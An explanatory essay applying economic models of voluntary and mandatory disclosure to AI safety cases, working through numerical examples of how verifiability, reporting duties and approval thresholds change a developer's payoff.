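# Does mandatory verifiability of safety claims raise or lower an AI developer's payoff?

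## What it means to make a safety claim verifiable

AI developers increasingly have to persuade someone outside the company that a new model is safe enough to use, such as a government agency with the power to approve it or a business customer deciding whether to build on it. The developer knows more about the model than this audience does and has a stake in the decision. Economists have studied such situations since about 1980 in models of disclosure, where an informed party decides what evidence to show and a sceptical audience decides how to reward it. Their work bears on whether an AI developer ends up better or worse off when it has to open its safety claims to checking.

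A developer that wants to offer a new large language model to anyone with a free online account might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what one could look like for such a model. The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, defined as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model is too weak to do that kind of harm even if it tried, because it stays below a set of capability red lines. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack the model to find its faults) and a record of how experts chose the red lines. The case applies only to this way of releasing the model, and it lapses once later improvements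 use up a stated margin.

To make a safety claim verifiable, the developer has to start by assuming the system is unsafe and then argue that it is safe. Good test scores or a checklist of best practices would not qualify as such an argument.

The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it (e.g. an internal team or an independent auditor), and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator uses it to decide. Sometimes the regulator both reviews and decides. In nuclear power, an operator cannot get a licence to build or run a plant until the regulator approves its safety case. Firms in aerospace and self-driving cars also use safety cases to win customers' trust. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they create false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review.

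All this is at an early stage for the most advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

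### The evidence game

Economists model the developer's problem as an evidence game between a developer and a regulator, who can stand in for a customer or any other decision-maker. The evidence the developer holds is its "type". The regulator does not know the type and starts with a prior, its belief about safety before any report. The developer moves first and shows all, some or none of its evidence. The regulator then updates its belief and picks a reward.

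The game's defining rule is that the developer may withhold evidence but cannot forge it. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) gives the example of a job candidate, who can withhold grades and test scores but cannot alter them. Without this rule, the game becomes cheap talk, where a developer can make any claim regardless of what it knows.

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, add two assumptions about what the players want. Every developer prefers a higher reward, whatever it has found, so the regulator learns nothing from a request for approval alone. The regulator wants the reward to fit the truth, and does worse the more the reward overshoots or undershoots it.

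Their worked example is about a professor negotiating a salary with a dean, but the same numbers work for a developer and a regulator. Suppose the reward is how widely the regulator lets the developer deploy its model, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the regulator tries to match it to how safe the model is. Half of all developers have no usable test result, and their models warrant 60 on average. A quarter have a favourable result and warrant 90. The last quarter have an unfavourable result and warrant 30. A developer with a favourable result shows it and gets 90. One with an unfavourable result hides it, and the regulator cannot tell it apart from a developer that has no result. The regulator therefore gives every developer that shows nothing the average for that group, which is (50% × 60 + 25% × 30) / 75% = 50.

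The regulator could instead move first, publishing a schedule of rewards and committing to it. Hart and colleagues prove that in evidence games this commitment does not help the regulator, as long as developers slightly prefer to tell the whole truth when hiding something gains them nothing.

It often helps to write the developer's payoff directly as a function of the regulator's final belief, without modelling the regulator's reasoning, as Escudé (2026) does in *Covert learning and disclosure*. If the regulator ends up assigning probability *p* to the model being safe, the developer gets *v(p)*, which never falls as *p* rises. The shape of *v* reflects approval rules, market prices and reputations.

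### Four changes that go by one name

People who want safety claims to be "more verifiable" can have quite different things in mind.

A safety claim is verifiable if only a developer for whom it is true can make it. Suppose every developer can stay silent, and those whose findings put the chance that their model is safe at 50% or higher can instead present an auditor's certificate saying so. If auditors add a stricter certificate at 90%, developers who meet that threshold can prove something they could not prove before, but no developer has to prove anything. Verifiability is full when every developer can prove exactly what it found. Otherwise it is partial, and some developers can withhold information to look like developers with different findings.

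Some claims can't be proven, however good the auditors are. In *Hotelling Lectures*, Lipman (2023) gives the example of playing the piano. Someone who can play can prove it by playing, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that they can't. The safety case sketched above has the same problem because it rests on a model's inability to do dangerous tasks. Completing such a task proves that the model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt.

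Mandatory disclosure differs from full verifiability because it requires developers to report whatever they found, which removes the option of silence. A developer that hires a trusted certifier but can stop the certifier from publishing has full verifiability. If it gives up the right to stop publication, it has put itself under mandatory disclosure. Neither arrangement requires a developer to test its model, so one that never tested whether its model helps people build biological weapons has nothing to report on the subject and has broken no reporting rule.

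A duty to look is mandatory testing, which requires the developer to run specified tests whether or not it would have chosen them. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) helps show why this is a separate matter. It identifies three assumptions within the standard one that an informed party can bind itself in advance: the audience knows which tests took place, it sees all of the results, and the results are genuine. A drug company may satisfy only the last of these, because it chooses which trials to run, on which patients, and which of them to include in its application. The health authority then has reason for caution even if every number in the application is real. Mandatory testing goes further than making the choice of tests public, because it takes that choice away from the developer.

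It is also in tension with the idea of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues contrast two ways to regulate. The regulator can prescribe particular tests, or it can let developers decide how to assess risk and then judge whether they have done enough. Safety cases take the second approach, and their flexibility is much of their appeal.

The last change is only in the regulator's beliefs, while the developer's evidence and legal duties stay the same. The regulator comes to expect that more evidence exists, so it grows more suspicious when it sees none. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, connects this to the "CSI effect", the finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence. In the 30-60-90 example, suppose the regulator now believes that 80% of developers have a test result instead of 50%, with good and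 bad results still equally common. It then thinks the silent group contains two developers hiding a bad result for every one with no result, so a silent developer earns 40 instead of 50.

Actual rules will tend to mix these. A law that required developers to run a named test and publish the score would impose both a testing duty and a reporting duty, and would probably also change what regulators expect from developers in other countries.

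### Before and after the results come in

Whether a developer gains from any of this depends on when one does the accounting. Its ex ante payoff is what it expects before it learns its evidence, averaged over everything it might find. Its interim payoff is what it gets once it knows. The same example shows how far apart the two can be. Compare a world where developers may stay silent with one where they must report whatever they found:

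| What the developer found | Share of developers | Reward if silence is allowed | Reward if reporting is mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result | 25% | 90 | 90 |
| No result | 50% | 50 | 60 |
| Unfavourable result | 25% | 50 | 30 |
| Average (ex ante) | | 60 | 60 |

Before a developer tests its model, the rule does not change its expected payoff. After the testing stage, the rule raises the payoff of a developer with no result by 10 points, because it is no longer pooled with developers hiding bad results, and lowers the payoff of a developer with a bad result by 20. So a company could sincerely take different positions on a disclosure bill before testing its next model and a month later, when it has a bad result.

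Rappoport also warns that when a regulator comes to expect more evidence, the effect on developers' average payoff depends on whether the regulator is right. If 80% of developers really do have results now, silence earns 40, but more developers can show a result worth 90, so the average is still 60. If the true figure is still 50%, the average drops to 52.5. A developer that can influence the regulator's expectations, but not its own actual chance of having results, is in the second case.

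### The shape of the reward

The average came to 60 in both columns of the table because the reward was proportional to the regulator's estimate. A rational regulator's updated beliefs, averaged across all the possible results, equal its prior. If the reward is a linear function of belief, the developer's expected gains from good results and losses from bad ones therefore cancel out. An earlier draft of Escudé's paper, Escudé (2024), *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, states that with a payoff linear in belief, the developer is indifferent among all the distributions of regulator beliefs that its evidence could produce.

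Approval is usually a yes-or-no decision, so a regulator approves above some level of confidence and refuses below it. Arieli and Stewart give an example of a buyer deciding whether to adopt a product, which applies equally well to a regulator deciding whether to approve a model. The model is safe or unsafe with equal probability. Approving a safe model is worth 1 to the regulator, approving an unsafe one is worth −3, and refusing is worth 0. If the regulator believes the model is safe with probability *p*, approval has an expected value of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), so the regulator approves once *p* reaches 3/4. The developer gets 1 if the model is approved and 0 otherwise.

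With no test, the belief that a model is safe stays at 1/2, and the developer gets nothing. A perfect test reveals whether the model is safe, so the developer wins approval half the time. The developer does better with a more lenient test that passes every safe model and a third of unsafe ones. Two thirds of all models then pass, and three quarters of those are safe, which is just enough for approval.

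| Test | Beliefs it leads to | Average payoff, approval at 3/4 | Average payoff, reward equal to belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | always 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Perfect | 1 or 0, equally often | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lenient | 3/4 (two times in three) or 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last column never moves. The threshold column does, because belief beyond 3/4 earns the developer nothing extra and belief just short of it is worthless. The direction isn't fixed either. If the regulator were content with a belief of 2/5, the untested model would already get through, and the perfect test would cut the developer's average from 1 to 1/2. (All of this takes for granted that the regulator knows which test the developer ran and sees the result, which is a lot to take for granted.)

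Lipman distinguishes an employer who pays a worker whatever the worker seems to be worth from one who can only hire or not hire at a fixed wage. Most developers probably face some of both, since a share price resembles the first employer and a licence resembles the second. Staged release would fall in between, with a payoff that rises in steps. Escudé uses such a payoff, which is 0 below a belief of 0.4, 1 from 0.4 up to 0.8, and 3 above that.

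### Bargaining position

In one sense, a developer's "bargaining position" is the reward that a given belief earns, which is the height of *v(p)*. Two developers may leave the regulator equally confident and still get different deals, for example because one has customers waiting in another country and can walk away.

The other meaning is the share a developer keeps when someone else sets the terms after seeing the evidence. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a buyer who can show a monopolist evidence of how much a product is worth to her before the monopolist makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the product is worth 10 to her but the seller charges 6 because it may be worth only that much, she keeps 4. If she proves that it is worth 10, the seller can charge 10 and she keeps nothing. An AI developer would be in the same position if a regulator or a large customer could learn from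 the safety case how much the deal was worth to the developer before setting the conditions.

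## When every claim can be proved

If a developer can prove everything it knows about its model, a law requiring it to do so may not change its payoff. Hart and Grossman (1980) made an early version of this argument in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*. Grossman (1981) extended it to any seller who knows how good a product is, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved much the same thing for a salesman who can conceal data but cannot falsify it, and noted that such economic models also fit a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

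In Grossman's example, a seller has a closed box containing between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but can be vague. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" on the label should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A box with no label must be empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

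The same reasoning works for developers. Suppose a developer's testing puts the chance that its model is safe at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely, and its reward equals the regulator's belief that the model is safe. If every developer stays silent, each gets the average, 0.5. The 0.8 developer does better by proving its result and getting 0.8. That leaves an average of 0.35 among the silent developers, so the 0.5 developer also does better by proving its result. Only the 0.2 developer stays silent, and the regulator, knowing this, gives silent developers a reward of 0.2. This process is called unraveling. A disclosure mandate would produce the same rewards for every developer, whereas in the 30-60-90 example it left the average unchanged but raised some developers' rewards and lowered others'.

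Milgrom's proof covers any number of types. A developer can always prove everything, so it never makes a report that leaves the regulator with an estimate below the truth. A rational regulator's estimates are also right on average, so they can never be too high either.

Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, there is no case for adding a disclosure law to a law against lying. He thought a broad disclosure law could do harm. If sellers must disclose every "material" fact, a buyer who later has bad luck can sue over something the seller left out. Sellers protect themselves by disclosing enormous amounts of information, much of it irrelevant, and buyers may no longer be able to tell who has the good product. He also asked readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution", since the theorem fails once disclosure is costly.

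### What unraveling takes for granted

The first assumption is that proof is free. In practice auditors charge fees, which matters later. Proof can come after the sale. Grossman's diamond seller can state the stone's weight and promise to take it back if it turns out lighter. This would work less well for the safety case described earlier, because a developer might not have the money to honour a guarantee against an event that kills 1,000 people.

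The regulator also has to know that the developer has a result. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If some developers really have no result, a developer with a bad result can pass for one of them, as happened in the 30-60-90 example.

Finally, whenever the regulator's belief about the developer improves, its payoff must strictly increase. Otherwise, the best developer has no reason to distinguish itself from the next best, and the process never starts.

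Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) note in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* that unraveling only requires each type to be able to prove something for which it is the worst case. Developers therefore don't need to be able to prove every true statement, because statements of the form "at least this good" are enough. Lipman compares these to showing someone your money. If you have $20, you can prove that you have at least $10, but you can't prove that there isn't more in another pocket. This is no obstacle with money, since people want to look rich and will show all they have. But a developer wants to prove that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, which is as hard as proving that you can't play the piano. If the safest developers can't prove this, they can't start the unraveling.

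Two further difficulties appear in the 1981 papers. Grossman accepts that a disclosure law seems useful when the buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", as with a house that could have any number of defects. A new AI model is probably more like a house than a box of apples. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the seller shows the most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. A regulator with time to read only three of 50 test results would be in the same position, and requiring the developer to publish the other 47 would not help the regulator much unless someone else read them.

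### When approval is all or nothing

We now drop the assumption that the developer's payoff always rises when the regulator's belief improves, and return to a regulator that approves a model once its belief about the model reaches some bar. Approval is again worth 1 to the developer and refusal 0, and the three types are unchanged.

Suppose the bar is 0.45. If nobody proves anything, the regulator keeps its belief at 0.5 and approves all three developers. The 0.8 developer would gain nothing by proving that it is better than the others, because it already has approval. If the law makes everyone disclose, the regulator refuses the 0.2 developer, and the ex ante payoff drops from 1 to 2/3.

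With the bar at 0.6, the average developer, whose chance of being safe is 0.5, no longer qualifies. If claims can't be checked, the regulator approves nobody. All three types would make any claim that won approval, so the regulator would learn nothing from it and its belief would stay at 0.5. If developers can choose to prove claims, the 0.5 and 0.8 developers both prove that their chance of being safe is "at least 0.5", which the 0.2 developer cannot do. The average of the two is 0.65, so the regulator approves both, and the ex ante payoff is 2/3. Under forced full disclosure, the regulator can tell the 0.5 developer from the 0.8 developer and approves only the latter, which lowers the payoff to 1/3.

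| | Average payoff, bar at 0.45 | Average payoff, bar at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot prove anything | 1 | 0 |
| Developers can prove anything, disclosure is voluntary | 1 or 2/3 | 2/3 or 1/3 |
| Developers must disclose everything | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The ability to prove a claim and the duty to prove it can move the developer's payoff in opposite directions. With the bar at 0.6, the ability can raise the payoff from 0 to 2/3, and the duty then cuts it to 1/3. Such a developer could reasonably campaign for better auditing standards and against a rule that makes it publish everything the auditors find. It would still prefer compulsory disclosure to a world where nobody can check its claims. With the bar at 0.45, it would prefer the world without checks, because the regulator would approve it there anyway.

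### Two equilibria, and who prefers which

The middle row of the table has two numbers in each column because the voluntary game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose the bar is 0.6 and the regulator reads "at least 0.5" as "exactly 0.5", as Grossman's buyer reads the label on the box, and so refuses anyone who says it. The 0.8 developer then proves 0.8, the 0.5 developer cannot win approval, and the outcome is the same as under a mandate. The regulator's scepticism is self-fulfilling because only the 0.5 developer might still say "at least 0.5". With the bar at 0.45, a regulator that refuses silent developers is similarly proved right, because every developer that can do better by making a claim makes one.

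Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study this range of outcomes when quality can take any value between 0 and 1 and the regulator has a limited number of options. They find that full revelation always gives the developer its lowest equilibrium payoff and that its best equilibrium gives a strictly higher one. Every average payoff in between is also an equilibrium payoff. The equilibria with withholding also pass economists' standard criteria for discarding implausible equilibria, so those criteria don't settle which equilibrium to expect.

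The regulator's preference is clearer, since it does better with full disclosure. Suppose that approving a model is worth its chance of being safe minus the bar. With the bar at 0.45, the regulator gets an average of 0.05 from approving everyone and 0.13 under full disclosure. With the bar at 0.6, it gets 0.03 if the top two types make the same statement and 0.07 if it can tell them apart. A regulator would therefore like a reputation for scepticism, and if it can't get one, a mandate has the same effect. Shishkin and colleagues note that voluntary disclosure can mix a large share of low-quality cases with high-quality ones, leaving whoever has to decide considerably worse off.

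### How close a developer can get to its commitment payoff

The developer's best equilibrium can still fall short of its commitment payoff, which is what it could expect if it could bind itself in advance to a public testing and reporting plan. With the bar at 0.6, the ideal plan gives the same favourable report to every 0.8 developer, every 0.5 developer and a quarter of the 0.2 developers. The average quality in this group is exactly 0.6, so the regulator approves the whole group, and the developer's payoff is 3/4, compared with only 2/3 under voluntary proof.

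Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, work out when the two payoffs coincide. Each type must get at least its full-information payoff, meaning what it would get if the regulator knew the truth, because otherwise it would prove the truth. Each type's outcome must also be deterministic.

The ideal plan meets the first condition, since only the 0.8 developer could win approval on the truth alone, and the plan always approves it. It fails the second because a developer that knows it is at 0.2 won't accept a one-in-four chance of approval when it can make a statement that wins approval. It will make that statement every time, so the average quality behind the statement falls to 0.5 and the regulator stops approving. The lenient test described earlier, which passed a third of unsafe models, has the same weakness. It earned the developer a payoff of 2/3, but a developer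 that already knows whether its model is safe, and can only choose what to prove, gets 1/2.

With the bar at 0.45, the ideal plan is to approve everyone. The developer can achieve this by staying silent, so it gets its full commitment payoff without committing to anything.

How much this matters depends on how finely developers differ in quality. For yes-or-no decisions, Titova and Zhang show that the shortfall in the developer's best equilibrium is smaller than the share of developers at the borderline type. In the example, the shortfall is 1/12 and a third of developers are at the borderline. If quality can be anything between 0 and 1, the shortfall disappears. For example, if every value is equally likely and the bar is still 0.6, every developer above 0.2 can prove "at least 0.2". Their average quality is exactly 0.6, so all of them win approval, which is 80% of developers. Forced disclosure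 would approve 40%. The regulator does no better with the 80% outcome than if it refused everyone.

The shortfall can also disappear if luck affects what a developer can prove. Titova and Zhang show that a developer facing a yes-or-no decision can then reach its commitment payoff even with only a few types. In this example, the shortfall would disappear if a flawed test let one in four of the 0.2 developers present the same evidence as the 0.5 developers.

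The condition about full-information payoffs implies that when developers can prove everything and the regulator knows they are informed, voluntary disclosure already guarantees each type the payoff it would get under a mandate. A mandate therefore can't make any type better off, whether one measures its payoff before or after testing. The developer with no result in the 30-60-90 example gained from a mandate only because it couldn't prove that it had no result to hide.

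### Staged release

A regulator with more than two options makes things harder for the developer. Shishkin and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells a product on its own or with an add-on, which can be recast as a regulator choosing between refusal, limited release and full release. Quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The regulator allows limited release if the average quality behind a report is at least 1/2 and full release if it is at least 3/4. Full release is worth 1 to the developer. The value of limited release varies, and the developer's average payoffs work out as follows:

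| Value of limited release | Forced disclosure | Best voluntary equilibrium | Commitment payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.609 | 0.613 |

In the last row, limited release is valuable enough that the ideal plan gives it to about two thirds of developers, up from three eighths in the row above. To admit weaker developers while keeping the group's average quality at 1/2, the plan must also include strong ones, with quality up to about 0.83. But any developer above 3/4 can prove its quality and get full release, so those developers leave the group. This time the plan fails because it gives some developers less than they would get if their quality were known, which cannot happen when the only choice is between yes and no. Before learning its quality, a developer would expect a slightly higher payoff if it could give up the ability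 to prove its best results.

The loss in this example is tiny compared with the loss from forced disclosure, but the same constraint can produce odd results. In another application, Shishkin and colleagues find that an expert trying to influence a voter with three alternatives can end up worse off when the voter becomes more favourable to the expert's first choice. By analogy, a regulator that lowered its bar for full release could leave some developers with a lower average payoff, because more of them could prove they meet the bar and leave the middle group, and fewer would remain to raise that group's average.

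## When the regulator cannot tell whether evidence exists

Unraveling depends on the regulator knowing that the developer has a result. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) dropped that assumption. Dye wanted to explain why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed the mathematics.

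The 30-60-90 example is this model with only two possible results. With a range of results, the model shows how bad a result has to be before a developer hides it, and how much hiding remains when nearly every developer has run the test.

### Where the cutoff falls

Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the developer's reward equals the regulator's estimate of that quality. With probability *q* the developer has a test result that reveals the quality exactly. Otherwise it knows no more than the regulator does. Whether it has a result doesn't depend on the model's quality. A developer with a result can show it or hide it, but a developer without one can't prove that it has none.

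All silent developers get the same reward, because the regulator can't tell them apart. A developer therefore shows its result if the result is higher than the reward for silence, and hides it otherwise. The cutoff *t* is the result at which the two are equal. The silent group consists of the untested developers, who make up 1 − *q* of the total and average 1/2, and the developers hiding results below *t*, who make up *qt* of the total and average *t*/2. So the cutoff has to satisfy

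*t* = [(1 − *q*) × 1/2 + *qt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

which rearranges to *qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0. The positive solution is

*t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

If *q* is 0.75, the cutoff is 1/3. A quarter of developers are untested and average 1/2, and another quarter are hiding results that average 1/6. Together, these silent developers average 1/3, which equals the cutoff, as it should.

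| Share of developers with a result | Cutoff | Share that stay silent | Share of the silent that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As *q* approaches 1, the cutoff approaches 0 and unraveling becomes complete, but slowly. In this example, the share of developers that stay silent is the square root of the share that are untested. Raising *q* from 75% to 96% cuts the untested share by more than a factor of six, but cuts silence only from 50% to 20%. When just 1% of developers have no result, another 9% have one and still stay silent, because the regulator cannot tell them apart from the untested.

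The cutoff is unique. If the regulator expects developers to hide more, it thinks a silent developer is more likely to be concealing something, but also that the concealed results are less bad on average. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) isolates the first effect. *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) points out that silence is worth least at the equilibrium cutoff. With *q* at 0.75, silence would earn 0.35 whether the regulator expected developers to hide everything below 0.2 or everything below 0.5, and no pattern of hiding can reduce the reward for silence below 1/3.

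Safety tests don't reveal quality exactly. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski show that the model still works if it uses the best estimate of quality given the test result instead of the true quality, as long as a better result means a higher estimate. The regulator may also read reports imperfectly. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that the cutoff remains unique with this kind of noise and that developers disclose more as the noise increases, probably because the regulator then treats a bad result as closer to average.

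Jung and Kwon also noticed that outside news can expose someone who is hiding evidence. Suppose *q* is 0.75 and a developer has kept quiet about a result of 0.2. An independent researcher then proves that the model's quality is no higher than 0.3. The value of silence falls in proportion, from 1/3 to 0.1, so the developer now does better by showing its 0.2, which is higher than the regulator expects. If the regulator can see when the test took place, it will also learn that the developer already had the result while it was silent.

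### What a duty to report changes

Suppose the law makes developers report whatever they found, and *q* is still 0.75. (A developer that expects such a law might test less, but here its chance of having a result is fixed.) Silence now proves that a developer is untested, so its reward rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Untested developers are a quarter of the total and gain 1/6 each, which adds 1/24 to the average payoff. Developers that were hiding results are another quarter. They used to get 1/3 and now get 1/6 on average, which subtracts 1/24. The worst of them loses the full 1/3, while one just below the cutoff loses almost nothing. Developers above the cutoff already showed their results, so their payoff doesn't change. The ex ante payoff is therefore 1/2 with or without the law.

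This would happen with any distribution of quality. Jung and Kwon's condition for the cutoff, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski write it, is

(1 − *q*)(*m* − *t*) = *q* × *H*(*t*)

where *m* is average quality and *H*(*t*) is the average amount by which results fall short of *t*, counting results above *t* as zero. The left side is what untested developers lose because the regulator suspects them, and the right side is what concealers gain by hiding among them. The equation that determines the cutoff is therefore the same one that makes the gains and losses from a mandate cancel out.

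All this assumes that developers obey. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a duty to disclose that is backed only by damages. A seller that hides a result may be found out after the sale and then owe the buyer some multiple of the overpayment. Dye finds that, for a wide range of parameters, higher damages lead to less disclosure. Buyers know they may get compensation later, so they pay more for a product whose seller has stayed silent, which makes silence more attractive.

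In the uniform example, if a developer sells its model to a customer and would on average have to pay back half of any overpayment, the cutoff rises from 1/3 to 0.39. A fine paid to the government would not affect the price this way, but if it were also half of the overpayment, the cutoff would stay at 1/3, because a developer with a bad result would still keep the other half by hiding the result. A flat fine would get more developers to disclose, but those just below the cutoff would do so first, because they have the least to gain from hiding, and those with the worst results would do so last.

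### Approval thresholds

The gains and losses cancel because each point of the regulator's estimate is worth the same to the developer. They usually don't cancel if the regulator can only approve or refuse. In the table, *q* is still 0.75, approval is worth 1 and refusal 0, and developers with results good enough for approval are assumed to show them whenever silence would not get them approved.

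| Bar for approval | Average payoff, silence allowed | Average payoff, reporting mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the bar at 0.25, the regulator approves silent developers because its estimate of their quality can't fall below 1/3, so every developer gets approval. Under a mandate, the regulator sees which developers have results under 0.25, 19% of the total, and refuses them.

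With the bar at 0.40, a silent developer can't get approval, so only the 45% of developers that can show a result of 0.40 or better do. The untested developers average 1/2 and would deserve approval, but the regulator can't distinguish them from developers hiding bad results. A mandate lets the regulator distinguish them, and their approval accounts for the whole rise in the approval rate from 0.45 to 0.70. No developer loses, because those hiding bad results were not getting approval anyway.

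With the bar at 0.60, untested developers fall short even when nobody suspects them, and a mandate makes no difference.

So the effect of the mandate depends on where the bar lies relative to 1/3, which is what a silent developer is worth under suspicion, and 1/2, which is what an untested developer is worth without suspicion. The mandate lowers developers' payoff if the bar is below both values, raises it if the bar is between them, and has no effect if the bar is above both.

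The middle row also has an equilibrium in which every developer stays silent and wins approval, because the overall average of 1/2 clears the bar, as in the earlier example with the bar at 0.45. Whether this equilibrium is plausible depends on how sure developers are of where the bar is, as discussed below.

### Expecting more evidence

As *q* rises, the reward for silence falls. The idea of a regulator expecting more evidence is clear when only one test is possible, but not when there are many kinds of test, because the regulator might come to expect more red-team reports and fewer benchmark scores.

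Rappoport defines the comparison using the idea that some developers can pass for others by leaving things out. A developer with a red-team report and a benchmark score can pass for one with only the score. One belief has "more evidence" than another if, for every such pair, the developer that could do the passing is more likely relative to the one it could imitate. In symbols, if *f* and *g* are two beliefs about what the developer holds, *f* has more evidence than *g* if

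*f*(*s*) / *f*(*s*′) ≥ *g*(*s*) / *g*(*s*′)

whenever a developer of type *s* can pass for type *s*′. In Dye's model this just means that every possible result has become more likely relative to having no result. The definition places no restriction on pairs that can't imitate each other, such as a developer with only a red-team report and one with only a benchmark score.

Rappoport's theorem is that if the regulator's belief shifts to one with more evidence, no developer gets a higher reward than before, whatever it holds and whatever the regulator's preferences are. Some do worse and some are unaffected. In the uniform example a developer that shows a result of 0.8 gets 0.8 at any *q*. The theorem also works in reverse. If two beliefs allow for the same types, and every developer does at least as badly under the first one with every possible regulator, then the first must have more evidence.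 (Both parts refer to the equilibrium that is best for the regulator, and they assume its preferences have a single best reward for each type, with smoothly diminishing returns.)

In Dye's model, the explanation is that developers who hide things have more evidence and worse models than the developers they imitate, so the regulator lowers its estimate when it gives them more weight. This explanation does not hold in general. Rappoport gives the example of a prosecutor who may have two witnesses. One witness who saw the defendant commit the crime at 8 a.m. helps the case. Adding a second who saw the defendant commit it at 11 a.m. gets the case thrown out. In equilibrium, the prosecutors who present nothing include some with no witness, some with one useful witness and some with both. A juror who expects more evidence thinks a silent prosecutor is more likely to have one useful witness, which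 is good for the prosecutor, but also more likely to have two contradictory ones, which is bad. Much of Rappoport's proof shows that the net effect on such a group can never be positive.

A regulator that comes to expect more test results will not necessarily become stricter with every developer. Suppose it first believes that a developer has zero, one or two results with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, then revises these to 40%, 20% and 40%. It now expects more results on average, but it has less reason to suspect a silent developer of hiding exactly one. With some preferences, the regulator will treat certain developers better than before.

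A reputation for honesty helps the developer. Suppose the regulator thinks that two thirds of the developers with results would report them whatever they showed. With *q* at 0.75, the payoff from silence then rises from 0.33 to 0.41, because fewer of the silent developers are hiding something. A reputation for keeping detailed records, one of Rappoport's examples of a shift towards more evidence, lowers the payoff from silence. A developer that advertises how thoroughly it tests its models therefore does worse if it says nothing about the next one.

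These comparisons hold the developer's actual evidence fixed and change only what the regulator believes about it. If testing actually becomes more common, each type of developer still does no better than before, but the average payoff can rise because the mix of types also changes. The theorem shows that, before any disclosure, a developer always wants the regulator to think it has less evidence.

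### Records with no known beginning

A developer with a long series of results may also choose how much of it to show. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, studies a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it approaches investors. The investors don't know when the trading began, so the fund can drop the early weeks and present only the recent ones. Even a long record may omit earlier losses. An AI developer that reports the last few rounds of a safety test, without saying how many rounds there were, puts the regulator in the same position.

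Jiang finds that the fund often shows more of its record than it needs to maximize the surplus of good weeks over bad ones, including some bad weeks at the start that it could have dropped. Only the surplus matters to an investor who takes the record at face value. Suppose the last six rounds of a safety test went fail, fail, pass, fail, pass, pass. The last two rounds have a surplus of two passes, and so do the last four, but in equilibrium the developer shows at least four. Developers with long records show long ones, so short excerpts come from those that have little else to show or would rather not show it, and the regulator's estimate is lower after a short excerpt.

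### Announcing the rewards in advance

Hart and colleagues proved that a regulator gains nothing by committing in advance to a schedule of rewards, because of the rewards it would have to give for bad results.

In the 30-60-90 example, the regulator gives 50 both to untested developers, which warrant 60, and to developers with a bad result, which warrant 30. To get the second group to come forward, it would have to promise at least as much for a bad result as for silence, even though a bad result warrants less. If it promised more for a bad result, it could bring at least one reward closer to the warranted level by lowering the reward for a bad result or raising the reward for silence. The best schedule therefore gives the same reward for both, and the best single reward is the group's average, 50, which the regulator would have given anyway. The regulator could persuade developers to hand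 over their bad results by giving 50 for those too, but it would have to promise not to act on them.

The general theorem is that the rewards are the same for every type of developer whether or not the regulator can commit. Experimenters have since tested this in the laboratory. It needs several conditions, and Hart and colleagues give a counterexample for each:

- A developer can always show everything it has.
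- If one developer can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can pass for the third.
- Every developer wants a higher reward, whatever it has found.
- Whatever the regulator believes, there is a single best reward, and it does worse the further it moves from that reward in either direction.
- A developer that gains nothing by hiding evidence shows all of it, and the regulator takes an unexpected report at face value.

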